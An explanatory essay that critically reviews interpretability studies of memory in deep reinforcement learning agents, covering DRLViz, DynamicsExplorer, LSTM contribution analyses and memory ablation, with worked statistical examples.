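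The experts had thirty-five minutes to study twenty episodes, which can contain up to 10,500 steps. At that maximum, they had a fifth of a second for each step. They had to pick a few episodes and a few rows of the heat map, so what they found depends on where they happened to look.

The hypothesis also depends on what the expert expected. According to the published study, Expert 1 had designed both the agent and the k-items task, and he was the main collaborator in building DRLViz. Jaunet, in *Transparency and Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead describes three experts from one laboratory who took no part in the design. The published study's account is probably right, because it is more specific and Jaunet repeats it in a 2022 doctoral thesis, *Deep Learning Interpretability with Visual Analytics*. Expert 1 therefore already had expectations when he looked at the heat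 map. The paper that introduced his task, by Beeching and colleagues, had already described on-off flags in the memory of a related agent. In the thesis, Jaunet warns of confirmation bias, saying that people who inspect a network tend to accept an explanation that fits their intuition and dismiss the others as artifacts.

### Two elements that switch near the health pack

Expert 1 first selected the steps from just after the agent collected the health pack (the third item) until it collected the soul-sphere (the last). He then sorted the rows by CHANGE and replayed the interval. Two elements were blue throughout the interval and gray during the rest of the episode. He called them flags and proposed that they indicate when the agent has the health pack and should look for the soul-sphere.

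Sorting by CHANGE is an odd way to find such elements, since it puts an evenly blue row at the bottom of the list. Either the shade of blue varied a good deal, or Expert 1 spotted the two rows far from the top during the replay. Either way, the formula did not select them for the steadiness that made them look like flags.

The timing is a bigger problem. When Expert 1 looked more closely, he noticed that the two elements were already active four steps before the agent collected the health pack, so their activity can't be a record of the collection. The agent was presumably walking straight toward the health pack at that point, so the elements may respond to a health pack close ahead and then hold their value.

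Recordings of a competent agent rarely show whether the elements record the collection of the health pack or the approach to it, because an agent that already has the red armor and comes within four steps of the health pack will nearly always take it. For the same reason, an element that switches just before the pick-up could serve the agent well as a marker of progress. The difference would show if something stopped the agent at the last moment. The elements should then go back to gray if they record the collection, but they might stay blue if they record the approach. In that case, the agent might set off for the soul-sphere without the health pack and lose the episode.

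DRLViz only replays episodes, so Expert 1 could not set up this case. He also could not test whether the agent uses the two elements at all, because that requires erasing them while the agent runs.

### How many elements would match by chance?

A memory of 128 elements offers many opportunities for coincidence. Suppose that none of them has anything to do with the health pack, and that each one switches once per episode, at a random step out of 525. The steps within five of a given event form a window of 11, so the expected number of elements that switch inside it is

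$$128 \times \frac{11}{525} \approx 2.7$$

The chance that at least one element switches near the moment of collection is about 93 percent, so an expert who looks for such a row will usually find one. Under these assumptions, the two that Expert 1 found are no more than would be expected by coincidence.

The true number could be lower or higher. Many elements fluctuate or never change, and if only 20 of the 128 behave like flags, the expected number falls to 0.4. But an episode ends when the agent takes the last item, so successful episodes are shorter than 525 steps. If an episode lasts 250 steps, the expected number for all 128 elements rises to 5.6.

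The best protection is to look at the same element in other episodes. If the episodes are independent, the expected number of elements that switch near the event in all three of them is

$$128 \times \left(\frac{11}{525}\right)^3 \approx 0.001$$

This small number depends on switches being rare and evenly spread. Real switches probably cluster when the picture changes abruptly, such as when a large item appears, and some elements switch many times. The table gives the expected number of chance matches under three invented assumptions.

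| Behavior of the 128 elements | 1 episode | 2 episodes | 3 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch each, at a random step | 2.7 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| One switch each, half of them in the busiest tenth of the episode, where the event also falls | 13 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Ten switches each, at random steps | 24 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

In the first case, an element that matches in three episodes is almost certainly related to the event in some way. In the last case, one unrelated element will typically still match after three episodes, but an expert would probably reject it because it also switches at other times.

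DRLViz makes this check easy because the rows stay in the same order from one episode to the next. But Jaunet and colleagues describe the check for only one of the elements the experts singled out, the one Expert 3 found. They don't report whether Expert 1's pair behaved the same way in any of the other 19 episodes.

Even 20 matches would only rule out coincidence. An element that responds to a health pack close ahead will switch shortly before every collection, so it will always appear to confirm the wrong reading. To decide between two readings, an expert needs an episode in which the readings predict different colors.

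### Seen but not yet collected

Expert 2 first sorted the rows by STABLE and zoomed in on one element. It became active when the agent first saw the health pack and stayed active until the agent collected it, which it has to do after collecting the red armor. Expert 2 noted that the element was active regardless of what the agent had collected, and he interpreted it as a flag for whether the agent has seen the health pack.

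This label doesn't quite fit, because a flag for having seen the health pack should stay on after the agent picks it up. An element that turns off at the pick-up better fits "seen and still to be collected". This information would be useful in the maze, because an agent that has just taken the red armor could then behave differently depending on whether it has already passed the health pack.

Expert 2's element turns on near one event and off near another, which makes coincidence less likely. If every element switched twice at random, an average of about 0.1 elements would have one switch near each of two given events. This figure applies only if the expert names the events before looking at the rows. Before the final pick-up, an episode contains seven obvious events: the first sight of each of the four items and the collection of the first three. These form 21 pairs, so an expert who accepts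 any pair can expect about 2.4 chance matches per episode, provided the events are well separated.

Expert 2 then switched on the saliency overlay and replayed an episode in which the agent came across the soul-sphere before collecting the red armor. The soul-sphere was in view, but the overlay did not brighten there, and he saw no change in the memory. He first guessed that the agent had not perceived it. Toward the end of the episode, with the other three items collected, the agent met the soul-sphere again. This time the overlay brightened on it, and both the memory and the agent's behavior changed. Expert 2 concluded that the agent had intentionally ignored the soul-sphere until its turn came.

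This comparison is better than a single match between a row and an event, because the object stayed the same while the agent's progress differed. But the two pictures presumably also showed the object from different distances and angles, and either difference could affect the overlay.

Saying the agent "ignored" the sighting also goes beyond what Expert 2 observed. The overlay marks what affects the current action, so it would stay dark if the agent stored the sighting for later without changing course. The heat map would have shown a large change in a few rows, but a person could easily miss a slight shift in a hundred rows.

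Touching a wrong item ends the episode, and the agent usually finishes the task, so it must react to items whose turn has not come, at least when they are in its way. The soul-sphere in this episode may have been too far away to make a difference.

### One element through several episodes

Expert 3 began with the t-SNE plot. He circled one group of dots and found that they were consecutive steps, from the start of the episode until the green armor, the first item, came into view. He interpreted the group as the agent's first objective, collecting the green armor. But the group ended when the agent saw the armor, before picking it up, so "searching for the first item" describes it better.

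The stronger evidence for an objective is where the group of steps ended. The fact that the steps were consecutive is weak evidence, because t-SNE tends to draw any stretch of an episode as a thread.

Expert 3 then sorted the rows for these steps by STABLE. One element was blue until the green armor came into view and orange from then on. He interpreted it as a flag that records whether the agent has seen the green armor. He is the only one of the three experts reported to have examined his element in more episodes, and he revised his interpretation as he did.

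| Episode | In view at the start | Color of the element | Effect on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Red armor | Blue until the green armor comes into view, then orange to the end | Suggests a flag for "has seen the green armor" |
| Second | No armor | Gray at the start | Counts against that flag, which should have been blue |
| Third | Green armor | Orange throughout | Fits; Expert 3 now reads the element as "has seen an armor" |
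| Not specified, after the agent has collected the green armor | Red armor is in view at this later point | Still orange | Expert 3 adds "has collected the green armor" |

According to the caption of the figure that summarizes the study, the element stays orange until the agent sees the green armor. This contradicts the text and the third episode, so it is probably a mistake, although the thesis repeats it.

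The revised reading needs three values to fit all the observations. The element is gray while the agent has seen no armor, blue when it has seen only the red one, and orange once it has seen the green one. A yes-or-no flag would not have changed color when the second armor appeared in the first episode, because the agent had seen an armor from the first step. The gray needs no special explanation, because every element normally starts at zero. Expert 3's addition is also unnecessary. The element stays orange after the pick-up because the agent has still seen the green armor.

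His addition makes sense under a rival reading. The element might follow whichever armor the agent saw last until the agent collects the green one, and then stay fixed. An expert with this idea would expect the red armor to turn the element blue again, and would take its failure to do so as a sign that picking up the green armor matters.

An expert could tell the two hypotheses apart with an episode in which the agent sees the green armor, turns away without taking it, and then sees the red armor. The element would stay orange if it records that the agent has seen the green armor, and turn blue if it follows the last armor seen. The 20 recordings may well have included such an episode, but finding it would have meant replaying them one by one or checking the timelines of items in view.

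The first reading predicted the wrong color in the second episode, which made that episode more informative than the third. The third episode fit both the first reading and the revised one, so it couldn't help the expert choose between them. An expert therefore learns more from repeating an observation under varied conditions than from repeating it often.

Expert 3's element is also a reason to show the sign of each value in the heat map, because absolute values would have hidden the switch that first caught his attention.

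### Does the agent remember where items are?

By the end, the experts agreed that the agent solves the task one item at a time and that its memory stores which items it has collected, not the positions of the items it has seen.

The first half has good support. The soul-sphere affected the agent's behavior only when it was the next item in the order, and a rule of always pursuing the next item is enough to solve the task.

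The second half is more surprising, because the task was meant to encourage the opposite. Beeching and colleagues designed it to test whether an agent can explore efficiently, collect items in a set order, and remember where items are so that it can return to them. If the experts are right, this agent doesn't remember where items are and loses little reward as a result. Expert 1 had also seen the agent go back into a dead end and concluded that its memory did not contain the dead end.

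But two of the memory elements that the experts interpreted do not fit the claim that the agent stores only what it has collected. Expert 2's element was active from when the agent first saw the health pack until it collected it. Expert 3's element changed when the green armor came into view, before the agent had collected it. If either interpretation is roughly right, the memory also contains information about items the agent has seen but not yet collected, although this information falls short of a position.

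The evidence that the agent did not store positions is that nobody found any, but the experts were unlikely to find them with their methods, however the agent might have stored them.

Suppose an element holds the direction of the soul-sphere relative to the agent. Six 15-degree right turns change that direction by 90 degrees, so the element has to change at every turn. Sorting by STABLE, which two of the three experts relied on, would put it near the bottom. The derived metrics would not help to label it either, because the timeline for an item's direction covers only the agent's field of view and has no value when the item is behind the agent.

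Suppose instead that an element holds the soul-sphere's position on the map of the maze. Its value would stay constant after the first sighting, so STABLE could find it, but the value would depend on the maze, perhaps −0.7 in one episode and 0.2 in the next. A careful expert who compared episodes would see a blue row in one and a faintly orange row in another, and would probably discard the element as unreliable. The agent could also spread a position over many elements, none of which looks remarkable alone.

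An analyst could use the recordings for a simple test of whether the agent remembers items' positions. The test would compare episodes in which the agent sees the soul-sphere before needing it with episodes in which it doesn't. For each episode, the analyst would divide the number of steps the agent takes from the health pack to the soul-sphere by the length of the shortest route. If the agent remembers positions, this ratio should be lower when it has already seen the soul-sphere. The comparison would need more than 20 episodes. It would also have to account for the maze's layout, because an item seen early probably lies in an open area, where any search is faster. A more direct method is to train a probe to predict the items' positions from the hidden state.

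Jaunet and colleagues present the experts' findings as hints for forming hypotheses, not as established results. They concede that DRLViz may be unable to confirm or deny these hypotheses, which researchers can then study outside the tool, for instance with statistics. Jaunet later described having to test hypotheses elsewhere as a limitation to work on.

### What the experts thought of the tool

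The experts liked DRLViz on the whole. Experts 1 and 2 called it easy to use and interesting for explaining the agent's behavior. Expert 3 felt "overwhelmed at first" but soon got used to it.

All three experts rated the t-SNE plot the most useful view, and each used it as the starting point for at least one episode. Jaunet mentions in the thesis that even experienced users of such systems often wonder where to begin. The heat map has no obvious place to start, while the t-SNE plot shows a handful of groups that a user can select and replay. The plot can help in this way even if it is inaccurate, because a group only has to lead the user to some interesting steps.

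The experts had more trouble with the rows. They said sorting helped them find the elements they wanted, but Expert 2 struggled to understand how the different sorting formulas worked, especially the one-dimensional t-SNE ordering. Expert 3 did not fully see how that ordering helps. All three found the zoom on the memory unintuitive because they lost sight of the rows they wanted to focus on. Expert 1 thought zooming would be more useful on a memory larger than 128 elements.

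This is a fairly serious weakness, because the tool is meant for picking out a small set of rows. Jaunet and colleagues accept that the study only partly validates that goal. The experts suggested a horizontal zoom, to look at a short interval more closely, and a way to select in both directions at once that keeps the cells square.

A study with three participants gives little evidence of how easy a tool is to learn, particularly when one of them helped to build it. Jaunet's thesis makes this point about visual tools in general. According to Jaunet, early reviewers of DRLViz called the evaluation a weak point. Jaunet replied that few people have the expertise to take part in such a study.

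Expert 3 made the most promising suggestion. He found it handy to drag a derived metric over the heat map and compare it with the rows, and he proposed that the tool sort the rows by that metric, so that elements that respond when an item comes into view would rise to the top. The SIMILAR formula already does most of this and would only have to accept all the steps at which the item is in view instead of one interval.

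Sorting by a metric would let an expert test all 128 elements against every metric within seconds. In a single episode, this would also turn up more coincidental matches than a search by eye. But a computer can just as easily calculate the score over all 20 recordings, which would move elements that matched one episode by accident down the list.

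## How is an error traced back to the memory?

While exploring the k-items episodes in DRLViz, Expert 1 noticed that the agent only turned right for almost 15 steps. The replay showed it in a dead end, turning until it faced back the way it had come. He then found a similar run of right turns, in which the agent escaped from the same dead end. According to Jaunet and colleagues, he concluded that the agent returned there while searching for items because the dead end was not in its memory.

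The agent's return to the dead end is not strong evidence that it failed to store the dead end. It may have stored the dead end but never learned to use the information, or it may have lost the information before it came back. Failing to find a row in the heat map that marks the dead end is not conclusive either. A failed search is stronger evidence when the search was more likely to succeed if the information was there. If a stored dead end would produce a visible row one time in five, a failed search raises the probability that the agent didn't store it from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If a stored dead end would produce a visible row 19 times out of 20, the same failed search raises that probability from 50 percent to 95 percent.

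Stored information can be hard to see even when the network relies on it. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that outputs two yes-or-no features of its input, one simple to compute and one complex. The network got both right on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for over half of the variance and the complex one for only about 5 percent. A plot of the directions with the most variance showed clear groups for the simple feature and no clear trace of the complex one.

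The experiments come from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which also found that features common in the training data take up more of the variance than rare ones. Expert 1 remarked that an agent may encounter fewer dead ends as it improves, so any record of them could be faint. The percentages come from a network without recurrence and don't carry over to a GRU, but a GRU can have the same problem.

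*Modulation of temporal decision-making in a deep reinforcement learning agent* (2025) describes an agent that kept track of time only if its network had an LSTM layer. The researchers plotted the main directions of variation in the LSTM's hidden states over the first 100 steps. They saw complex oscillations but no sign of a timer, so the plot did not explain how the agent used the layer to keep time.

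Expert 1 also had no comparable run in which the agent avoided the dead end. With such a run, he could have looked for differences in the memory before the two runs diverged. *DynamicsExplorer* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool built around this kind of comparison.

### A ball in a maze

The agent in DynamicsExplorer controls a robot arm that tilts a circular maze to roll a ball from the outermost ring through a series of gates into the center. The task comes from *Sim-to-Real Transfer Learning using Robustified Controllers in Robotic Tasks involving Complex Dynamics* (van Baar, Sullivan and colleagues, 2018). The reward is +1 for each gate the ball passes toward the center, −1 for each gate it passes the other way, and 0 otherwise. The agent can tilt the maze by one degree in either direction around the x-axis or the y-axis (X+, X−, Y+ and Y−), or leave it as it is. The tilt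 cannot exceed five degrees.

The agent receives about four pictures a second. A single picture shows where the ball is but not how fast it is rolling, so the agent needs memory to estimate the speed. Its memory is an LSTM with 256 elements. In van Baar and colleagues' design, the LSTM also receives the last action and the last reward, unlike the k-items agent's GRU.

Engineers train such agents in a simulator because training on a real robot is slow, but the simulated friction never quite matches the real one. Van Baar and colleagues found that randomly varying the friction and other physical settings during training helps. An agent trained this way needed about 55,000 further steps on the real robot, against at least 220,000 for an agent trained with fixed settings. By contrast, He and colleagues trained their agent with fixed settings, using a single friction value for four million steps,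 and then tested it in the simulator with other values. Some failures were therefore to be expected, and they wanted to find out when these occur and what happens in the memory.

The tests combined 12 starting points, evenly spaced around the outermost ring, with 10 friction values from zero to twice the training value. That makes 120 episodes of at most 400 frames each. (The text gives the training friction as $10^{-7}$, but the labels in the screenshots fit a range ten times higher, so one of the two is probably a misprint.)

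### Finding the failures

Replaying 120 episodes one by one would take a long time, so DynamicsExplorer first groups them by the path of the ball. For two paths $A$ and $B$, it takes each point of $A$, finds the nearest point of $B$, and averages the distances. It then does the same from $B$ to $A$ and averages the two results:

$$d(A \to B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A}\, \min_{q \in B} \lVert p - q\rVert, \qquad d_M(A,B) = \frac{d(A \to B) + d(B \to A)}{2}$$

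Suppose one ball stops at a gate, with path points at 0, 1 and 2 along a line, and another rolls past the gate, with points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Every point of the short path also lies on the long one, so the average distance from the short path to the long one is 0. In the other direction, the last two points of the long path are 1 and 2 away from the short path, so the average over its five points is 0.6. The final distance is the mean of the two averages, 0.3. The first direction alone would give a distance of 0, even though the second ball rolled past the gate.

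The tool starts with each path in its own group and keeps merging the two groups with the smallest average distance between their members. A slider sets how far the merging goes. The tool then draws each group as an outline around the area its paths cover most often. A linked chart shows the range of friction, distance traveled, number of frames and average speed within each group. The chart is necessary because the distance measure ignores time, so a slow ball and a fast ball that follow the same path can end up in the same group.

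Two kinds of failure stood out. In some episodes with relatively high friction, the ball got stuck in an outer ring and traveled only a short distance in the full 400 frames. In others, with low friction, the ball rolled past the gate it should have entered, mainly when it started at the top right of the maze.

The expert who had developed the agent expected low friction to cause overshoots, because it makes the ball faster. But he had assumed the starting point would make no difference. The overview of the ball's paths showed him that it did, so he did not need to look at the memory.

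### From elements to components

To display the memory, He and colleagues reduce its 256 elements to a smaller number of rows using principal component analysis, or PCA. They pool the hidden states from all test episodes and treat each one as a point in 256 dimensions. PCA finds the direction along which these points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. Each direction $v_j$ is a principal component. With $\bar h$ for the average hidden state, the score of component $j$ at any step is

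$$s_j = (h - \bar h) \cdot v_j$$

The heat map shows the scores of enough components to cover more than 90 percent of the variance. It puts the most variable component at the top, whereas the order of elements in DRLViz is arbitrary. But a feature can be important even if it carries little of the variance. One that carries 5 percent, like the complex feature in the example of Lampinen and colleagues, could lie entirely in the part that the heat map omits.

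He and colleagues also argued that different components are more likely to encode different information, because PCA minimizes the correlation between them. This doesn't follow, because uncorrelated components can still depend on the same variable. If a ball rolls around a ring at constant speed, its horizontal and vertical positions are uncorrelated over a full lap, although both depend on the ball's angle. PCA could represent that angle as two components, which an analyst might mistake for separate pieces of information.

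### Which components affect the action?

A component can vary a great deal without influencing the agent's choice, so DynamicsExplorer also calculates how much each one contributes to an action. The last layer gives every action $a$ a score by multiplying the hidden state by the action's weights $w_a$ and adding a constant $b_a$. Since the hidden state is the average state plus all the components, each multiplied by its score, we can split the action's score into parts:

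$$w_a \cdot h + b_a = \underbrace{w_a \cdot \bar h + b_a}_{\text{same at every step}} + \sum_j \underbrace{s_j\,(v_j \cdot w_a)}_{\text{contribution of component } j}$$

He and colleagues obtain the same contributions by setting all other component scores to zero, converting the result back into 256 elements and multiplying it by the action weights.

A two-element memory is enough to show the difference between a score and a contribution. Suppose the hidden state minus the average is (1, 0.5) and the action weights are (0.8, −0.6).

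| Component | Score $s_j$ | $v_j \cdot w_a$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_1 = (0.6,\ 0.8)$ | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 | 0 |
| $v_2 = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$ | −0.8 + 0.3 = −0.5 | −0.64 − 0.36 = −1.0 | 0.5 |

The first component has the larger score, so it would have the stronger color in a heat map of scores, but it contributes nothing to the action. The second contributes 0.5. Multiplying the state by the action weights also gives 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the two contributions account for the state's whole effect on the action.

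This calculation combines the two quantities that Jaunet and colleagues had to choose between for their display. The component's score is an activation, and $v_j \cdot w_a$ is the gradient of the action's score with respect to that component. A contribution is large only if neither quantity is close to zero.

An analyst still has to compare contributions across the actions, because a component that adds the same amount to all five scores doesn't change which action scores highest. The calculation also misses components that matter only for later actions, as does a display of gradients for the current action.

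### Lining up a failed run with a successful one

He and colleagues compared an overshooting run with a successful run from a similar starting point. Comparing them frame by frame would be misleading, because a faster ball reaches the same place in an earlier frame. DynamicsExplorer therefore aligns the runs with dynamic time warping (DTW), which pairs the frames of two sequences so that the total distance between paired frames is as small as possible. The pairs must stay in order, but one frame may pair with several frames of the other run.

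For sequences $p$ and $q$, DTW fills in a table in which $D_{i,j}$ is the lowest cost of aligning the frames up to $p_i$ with the frames up to $q_j$:

$$D_{i,j} = \mathrm{dist}(p_i, q_j) + \min\big(D_{i-1,j-1},\ D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1}\big)$$

In the first row and the first column, only one earlier entry is available. The last entry of the table gives the total distance, and tracing the smallest entries back from there gives the pairing. Mueller (2007) points out that checking every pairing would take exponential time, whereas filling the table takes time proportional to the product of the two lengths. The alignment on the screen may be one of several equally good ones.

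The user can align the runs by ball position or by hidden state. DynamicsExplorer then subtracts one memory from the other, shows the differences as a new heat map, and overlays the two runs' ball paths and maze tilts. In the comparison He and colleagues describe, the maze tilted further to the right in the successful run from frame 83 onward. They attribute this to one extra X+ action that the agent chose in the overshooting run.

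The difference in tilt is a useful finding, but the differences in memory are harder to interpret. The paper compares another pair of 30-frame stretches, in which the ball traveled distances of 24 and 14. After the stretches are aligned by position, the heat map compares the agent's memory for a fast ball and a slow ball at the same place. An agent that estimates speed correctly should have different memories in the two cases, so the analyst can't assume that a difference is part of the error.

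### Repairing the agent

He and colleagues trained the agent further with the ball always starting at the top right. After 300 additional steps, they repeated the tests with the same starting points and friction values, and the overshoots were gone. With random starting points, the additional training took about 10,000 steps to remove them.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this difference. If a random start puts the ball in the critical region one time in twelve, only about 830 of 10,000 steps come from there. That is still nearly three times 300, but He and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the remaining gap may be due to chance.

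Three hundred steps of additional training is surprisingly few. If a step is one frame, as in the work of van Baar and colleagues, 300 steps are about 70 seconds of play. Their agents updated the weights every 200 frames, so the repair would take one or two updates. It would be good to know whether it works every time. He and colleagues also don't say whether the additional training helped with the episodes in which the ball got stuck, and they did not test the repaired agent on the real robot.

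### Searching for the same memory pattern

For a closer comparison, He and colleagues matched an episode in which the original agent overshot with the repaired agent's episode that had the same starting point and friction value. The two agents' memories were very similar until just before the overshoot, when several components began to differ. The researchers selected the components whose difference exceeded a threshold and searched all the episodes for stretches in which these components behaved as they had in the overshoot.

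Subsequence DTW suits this search because it lets the match start and end anywhere in the episode, whereas ordinary DTW would have to align the short pattern with the entire episode. Skipping the beginning of the episode adds no distance, so the entries in the first row of the table are individual distances rather than running sums. The match can end wherever an entry in the last row is low enough.

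AudioLabs, a research group in Erlangen, teaches with a small example in which the pattern is 3, 0, 6 and the longer series is 2, 4, 0, 4, 0, 0, 5, 2. The rule above gives the following table of costs.

| Pattern | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **0** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| **6** | 7 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

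The lowest value in the last row is 2, in the column under the 5. Tracing back from it gives the stretch 4, 0, 0, 5. The 3 pairs with the 4, the 0 pairs with both zeros at no added distance, and the 6 pairs with the 5. The next best match is 4, 0, 4, which ends at the second 4 and has a distance of 3. A threshold of 2.5 returns only the first match, while 3.5 returns both. Ordinary DTW would have to match all eight numbers, for a distance of 11.

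In the maze study, each entry is a set of component scores instead of a single number, but the search works the same way. He and colleagues show the six closest matches. All six came from the original agent, and in each one the ball overshot at the same gate. They concluded that the memory pattern had contributed to the overshooting and that the additional training had fixed it.

### Did the memory pattern cause the overshoot?

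The six matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence. The search covered 240 episodes, 120 from each version of the agent. If ten of those episodes were overshoots, six episodes picked at random would all be overshoots about once in a billion tries.

But similar runs produce similar memories. The hidden state depends on the pictures the agent has received and its recent actions and rewards, so when the ball approaches the same gate in the same way at a similar speed, the network computes nearly the same hidden states. The six matches would therefore look alike even if the selected components had no influence on the tilt. A component that only records a fast ball near this gate would match as well as one that causes the mistake.

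The timing does not distinguish the two explanations either. The memories began to differ at about the time the runs diverged. Once the ball is in a different place, the agent receives different pictures, so its memory will differ too.

He and colleagues also selected the components in a way that favored their conclusion. They chose components that differed between an overshoot and a repaired run, then searched the same collection of episodes for similar values. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, because the same data are used both to select a feature and to test it. Components chosen because they separate an overshoot from a repaired run are likely to rank other overshoots above other repaired runs.

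Two further searches in DynamicsExplorer would have strengthened the evidence. The first would repeat the search with components that did not differ between the two runs. If it also returned six overshoots, the selected components would have no special connection to the failure. The second would use the ball's path instead of the memory, which the tool already allows. Some runs of the original agent might follow nearly the same path up to the gate and then enter it. If the memory pattern were absent from these runs, it would give the analyst information that the path does not.

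Even then, the evidence would only be correlational. The direct test is to change the selected components while the agent is running and see whether the ball still overshoots. He et al. mention adjusting the hidden state as future work.

The successful repair can't replace this test. He et al. chose the starting point for the additional training because they had seen from the ball's paths that the overshoots began there. An engineer with a table of starting points, friction values and outcomes could have found the same repair without looking at the memory. DynamicsExplorer made the failure easy to find, but the study doesn't show that reading the memory helped to fix it.

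### What does a component stand for?

He and colleagues also tried to find what individual components encode. They took a stretch of four frames in the outer ring in which the agent repeatedly chose Y+. Searching with one component returned stretches from other parts of the maze, including one with the same actions but a different ball position. They then selected the two components that differed most between this stretch and the original. Searching with these two returned eight stretches, all with the same actions and ball position as the original.

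This search is partly circular too, because components that differ between two places will naturally help to find one of them again. But He and colleagues also found that the same two components were among the highest contributors to Y+. The search did not guarantee this, because it did not use the action weights. The contributions also follow directly from the arithmetic of the last layer, so if a component contributes 0.5 to Y+, removing it at that step lowers the score of Y+ by exactly 0.5, although the agent may still choose Y+ if its lead is large enough.

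The two components therefore seem related to the ball's position and the tilt near one gate, and they support the action the agent takes there. He and colleagues could not extend this interpretation to the rest of the maze, possibly because the maze is round. A ball at the top needs a different tilt from a ball at the bottom to move toward the center, so a component that supports the right action in one place may be unhelpful in another. A single direction in the space of hidden states may not correspond to any simple fact that holds throughout the maze.

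He et al. mention two other limitations. The analyst still has to find interesting patterns by hand, and the tool shows only the LSTM's hidden state, not its cell state, where the agent may be storing information for later.

### How far back does a decision reach?

To trace an error fully, an analyst would also need to know which earlier pictures influenced it. Some of the same researchers had approached this problem a year earlier. Lee, van Baar and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of the contribution and temporal dependency of LSTM layers*, studied the ball-in-maze agent without PCA. For the chosen action $a$, they multiplied each element by its weight, set negative results to zero and calculated the element's share of the total:

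$$\text{share}_j = \frac{\max(0,\ w_{a,j}\, h_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ w_{a,k}\, h_k)}$$

If four elements have weighted values of 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and 0.1, their shares are 60, 33, 0 and 7 percent. The third element gets no share, although it lowers the action's score by 0.4.

At each step, fewer than 10 percent of the elements made up half of the total. Lee and colleagues call this sparsity, but a similar figure can arise without any specialization. If the activations and weights were independent random numbers from bell curves centered on zero, about 8 percent of the elements would make up half of the total.

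Lee and colleagues also picked out four elements that contributed only when the ball was in certain places, two of them in a small area and two in a single ring. All four came from one run on the real robot, in which the ball moved steadily inward. It reached the third ring at step 53 and the fourth at step 142, so any element that contributed only in the third ring also contributed only between those steps. Runs from other starting points, or runs in which the ball returns to an outer ring, could show whether an element's contribution depends on the ball's position or on the time.

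Lee and colleagues studied the influence of the past by counting the steps between the opening of one of an element's gates and the point when the element's share of the decision became large. A gate counted as open when its value rose above a threshold such as 0.5. Over 40 simulated runs, this delay was 10 steps or fewer when the ball was far from the center, but sometimes more than 20 when it was close. At the robot's frame rate, 20 steps take nearly five seconds. Lee and colleagues suggest that the ball accelerates faster near the center, so the agent needs more steps to slow it down before a turn.

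This delay doesn't identify the pictures that influenced the decision. An LSTM's output gate takes effect in the same step it opens, so if the element becomes important only later, its cell value must have changed, the gate must have opened further, or the other elements' contributions must have fallen. The information in the cell may also be much older than the opening of the gate. Information stored at step 10 could stay behind a closed gate until step 100 and affect the action at step 105. The measured delay would be 5 steps, but the relevant picture would be 95 steps old. Lee and colleagues call their results preliminary and say controlled experiments are still needed.

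Lee and colleagues also ran the agent without carrying the hidden state or cell state from one step to the next. It could still move the ball toward the inner rings, but it took longer to get through the last gate before the center than through the outer ones. They concluded that the agent uses its memory to choose better actions in the inner ring. This experiment is better evidence that the memory matters than the delays are, because it involved changing the network and observing the result. It doesn't show which information the agent was missing. The ball's speed is an obvious candidate, but the experiment also removed everything else in the memory.

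The obvious explanation of how memory helps an agent can be wrong. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained agents to find and pick up a red ball in a small grid world that they could see only part of. An agent with an LSTM succeeded 25 percentage points more often than one without memory. Most of this advantage came from tracking time, although the gap alone suggested that the agent remembered what it had seen. Knowing the time was useful because episodes ended after 32 steps and the reward shrank with time. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the current time step to a memoryless network the same size as the LSTM, the gap fell to 3.3 points. A simple linear model could also read the time step from the LSTM's state. An analyst who searched the LSTM agent's memory for places it had already visited would have missed the source of most of its advantage.

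## What happens when part of the memory is erased or the input is changed?

A recording can show that a memory element changes just before the agent turns, but not whether the agent would have turned without that change. To find out, researchers can use ablation, which means removing some of the network's internal values, usually by setting them to zero, and running the agent again. Lee and colleagues used an extreme form when they stopped the ball-in-maze agent from carrying any memory from one step to the next. Erasing only a few elements can show more precisely which parts of the memory matter.

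### Erasing elements by hand

Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf (2019), in *What if we Reduce the Memory of an Artificial Doom Player?*, presented this kind of experiment as an interactive article. Its agent is a smaller version of the one in DRLViz. It collects the same four items in the same order, but its GRU has 32 memory elements instead of 128. Before each decision, the program multiplies the hidden state $h_t$ by a mask $m$, a list of 32 zeros and ones:

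$$h'_t = m \odot h_t$$

The mask keeps the value of each element marked 1 and sets each element marked 0 to zero. The network's weights don't change, so the agent doesn't need to be retrained.

A designer chooses the length of the hidden state before training, and choosing too many elements wastes computation. The three $U$ matrices of a GRU with 32 elements contain 3,072 weights, while those of a GRU with 16 elements contain 768. The experiment also has a practical purpose here. Erasing elements from a trained agent can't reduce the computation already used to train it, but it could help the designer choose a size for the next agent. It's only a rough guide, because a network that can do without half of its elements after training may still have needed them to learn.

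There are about 4.3 billion possible masks for 32 elements, and about 601 million of them erase exactly half. Users can choose the elements by hand or apply one of several built-in strategies. Ranking the elements by some score and erasing them from the bottom up generally needs the fewest tests, since it gives only 31 masks to try. But a ranking scores each element separately and ignores how they work together. A more careful method would erase the element whose loss does the least harm, then look for the next one with the first still erased. Repeating this until all 32 are erased takes 528 tests, or 52,800 episodes at 100 episodes per test.

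According to Jaunet and colleagues, agents with a reduced memory may hesitate, run in circles or bump into walls they could have avoided with full memory. The current picture affects the action only through the hidden state, so erasing an element of that state can remove information about what the agent sees now as well as what it saw earlier. This may be why an agent bumps into a wall even though the wall is usually in the current picture.

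### Where does the mask go?

The effect of a mask depends on where in the network's calculation the program applies it.

| Where the mask applies | What an erased element can still do |
|---|---|
| Only to the copy of the new hidden state that the action layer receives | Store information and affect other elements |
| To the old hidden state, before the GRU computes the new one | Respond to the current picture and affect the current action |
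| To the new hidden state, before both the action layer and the next step receive it | Nothing |

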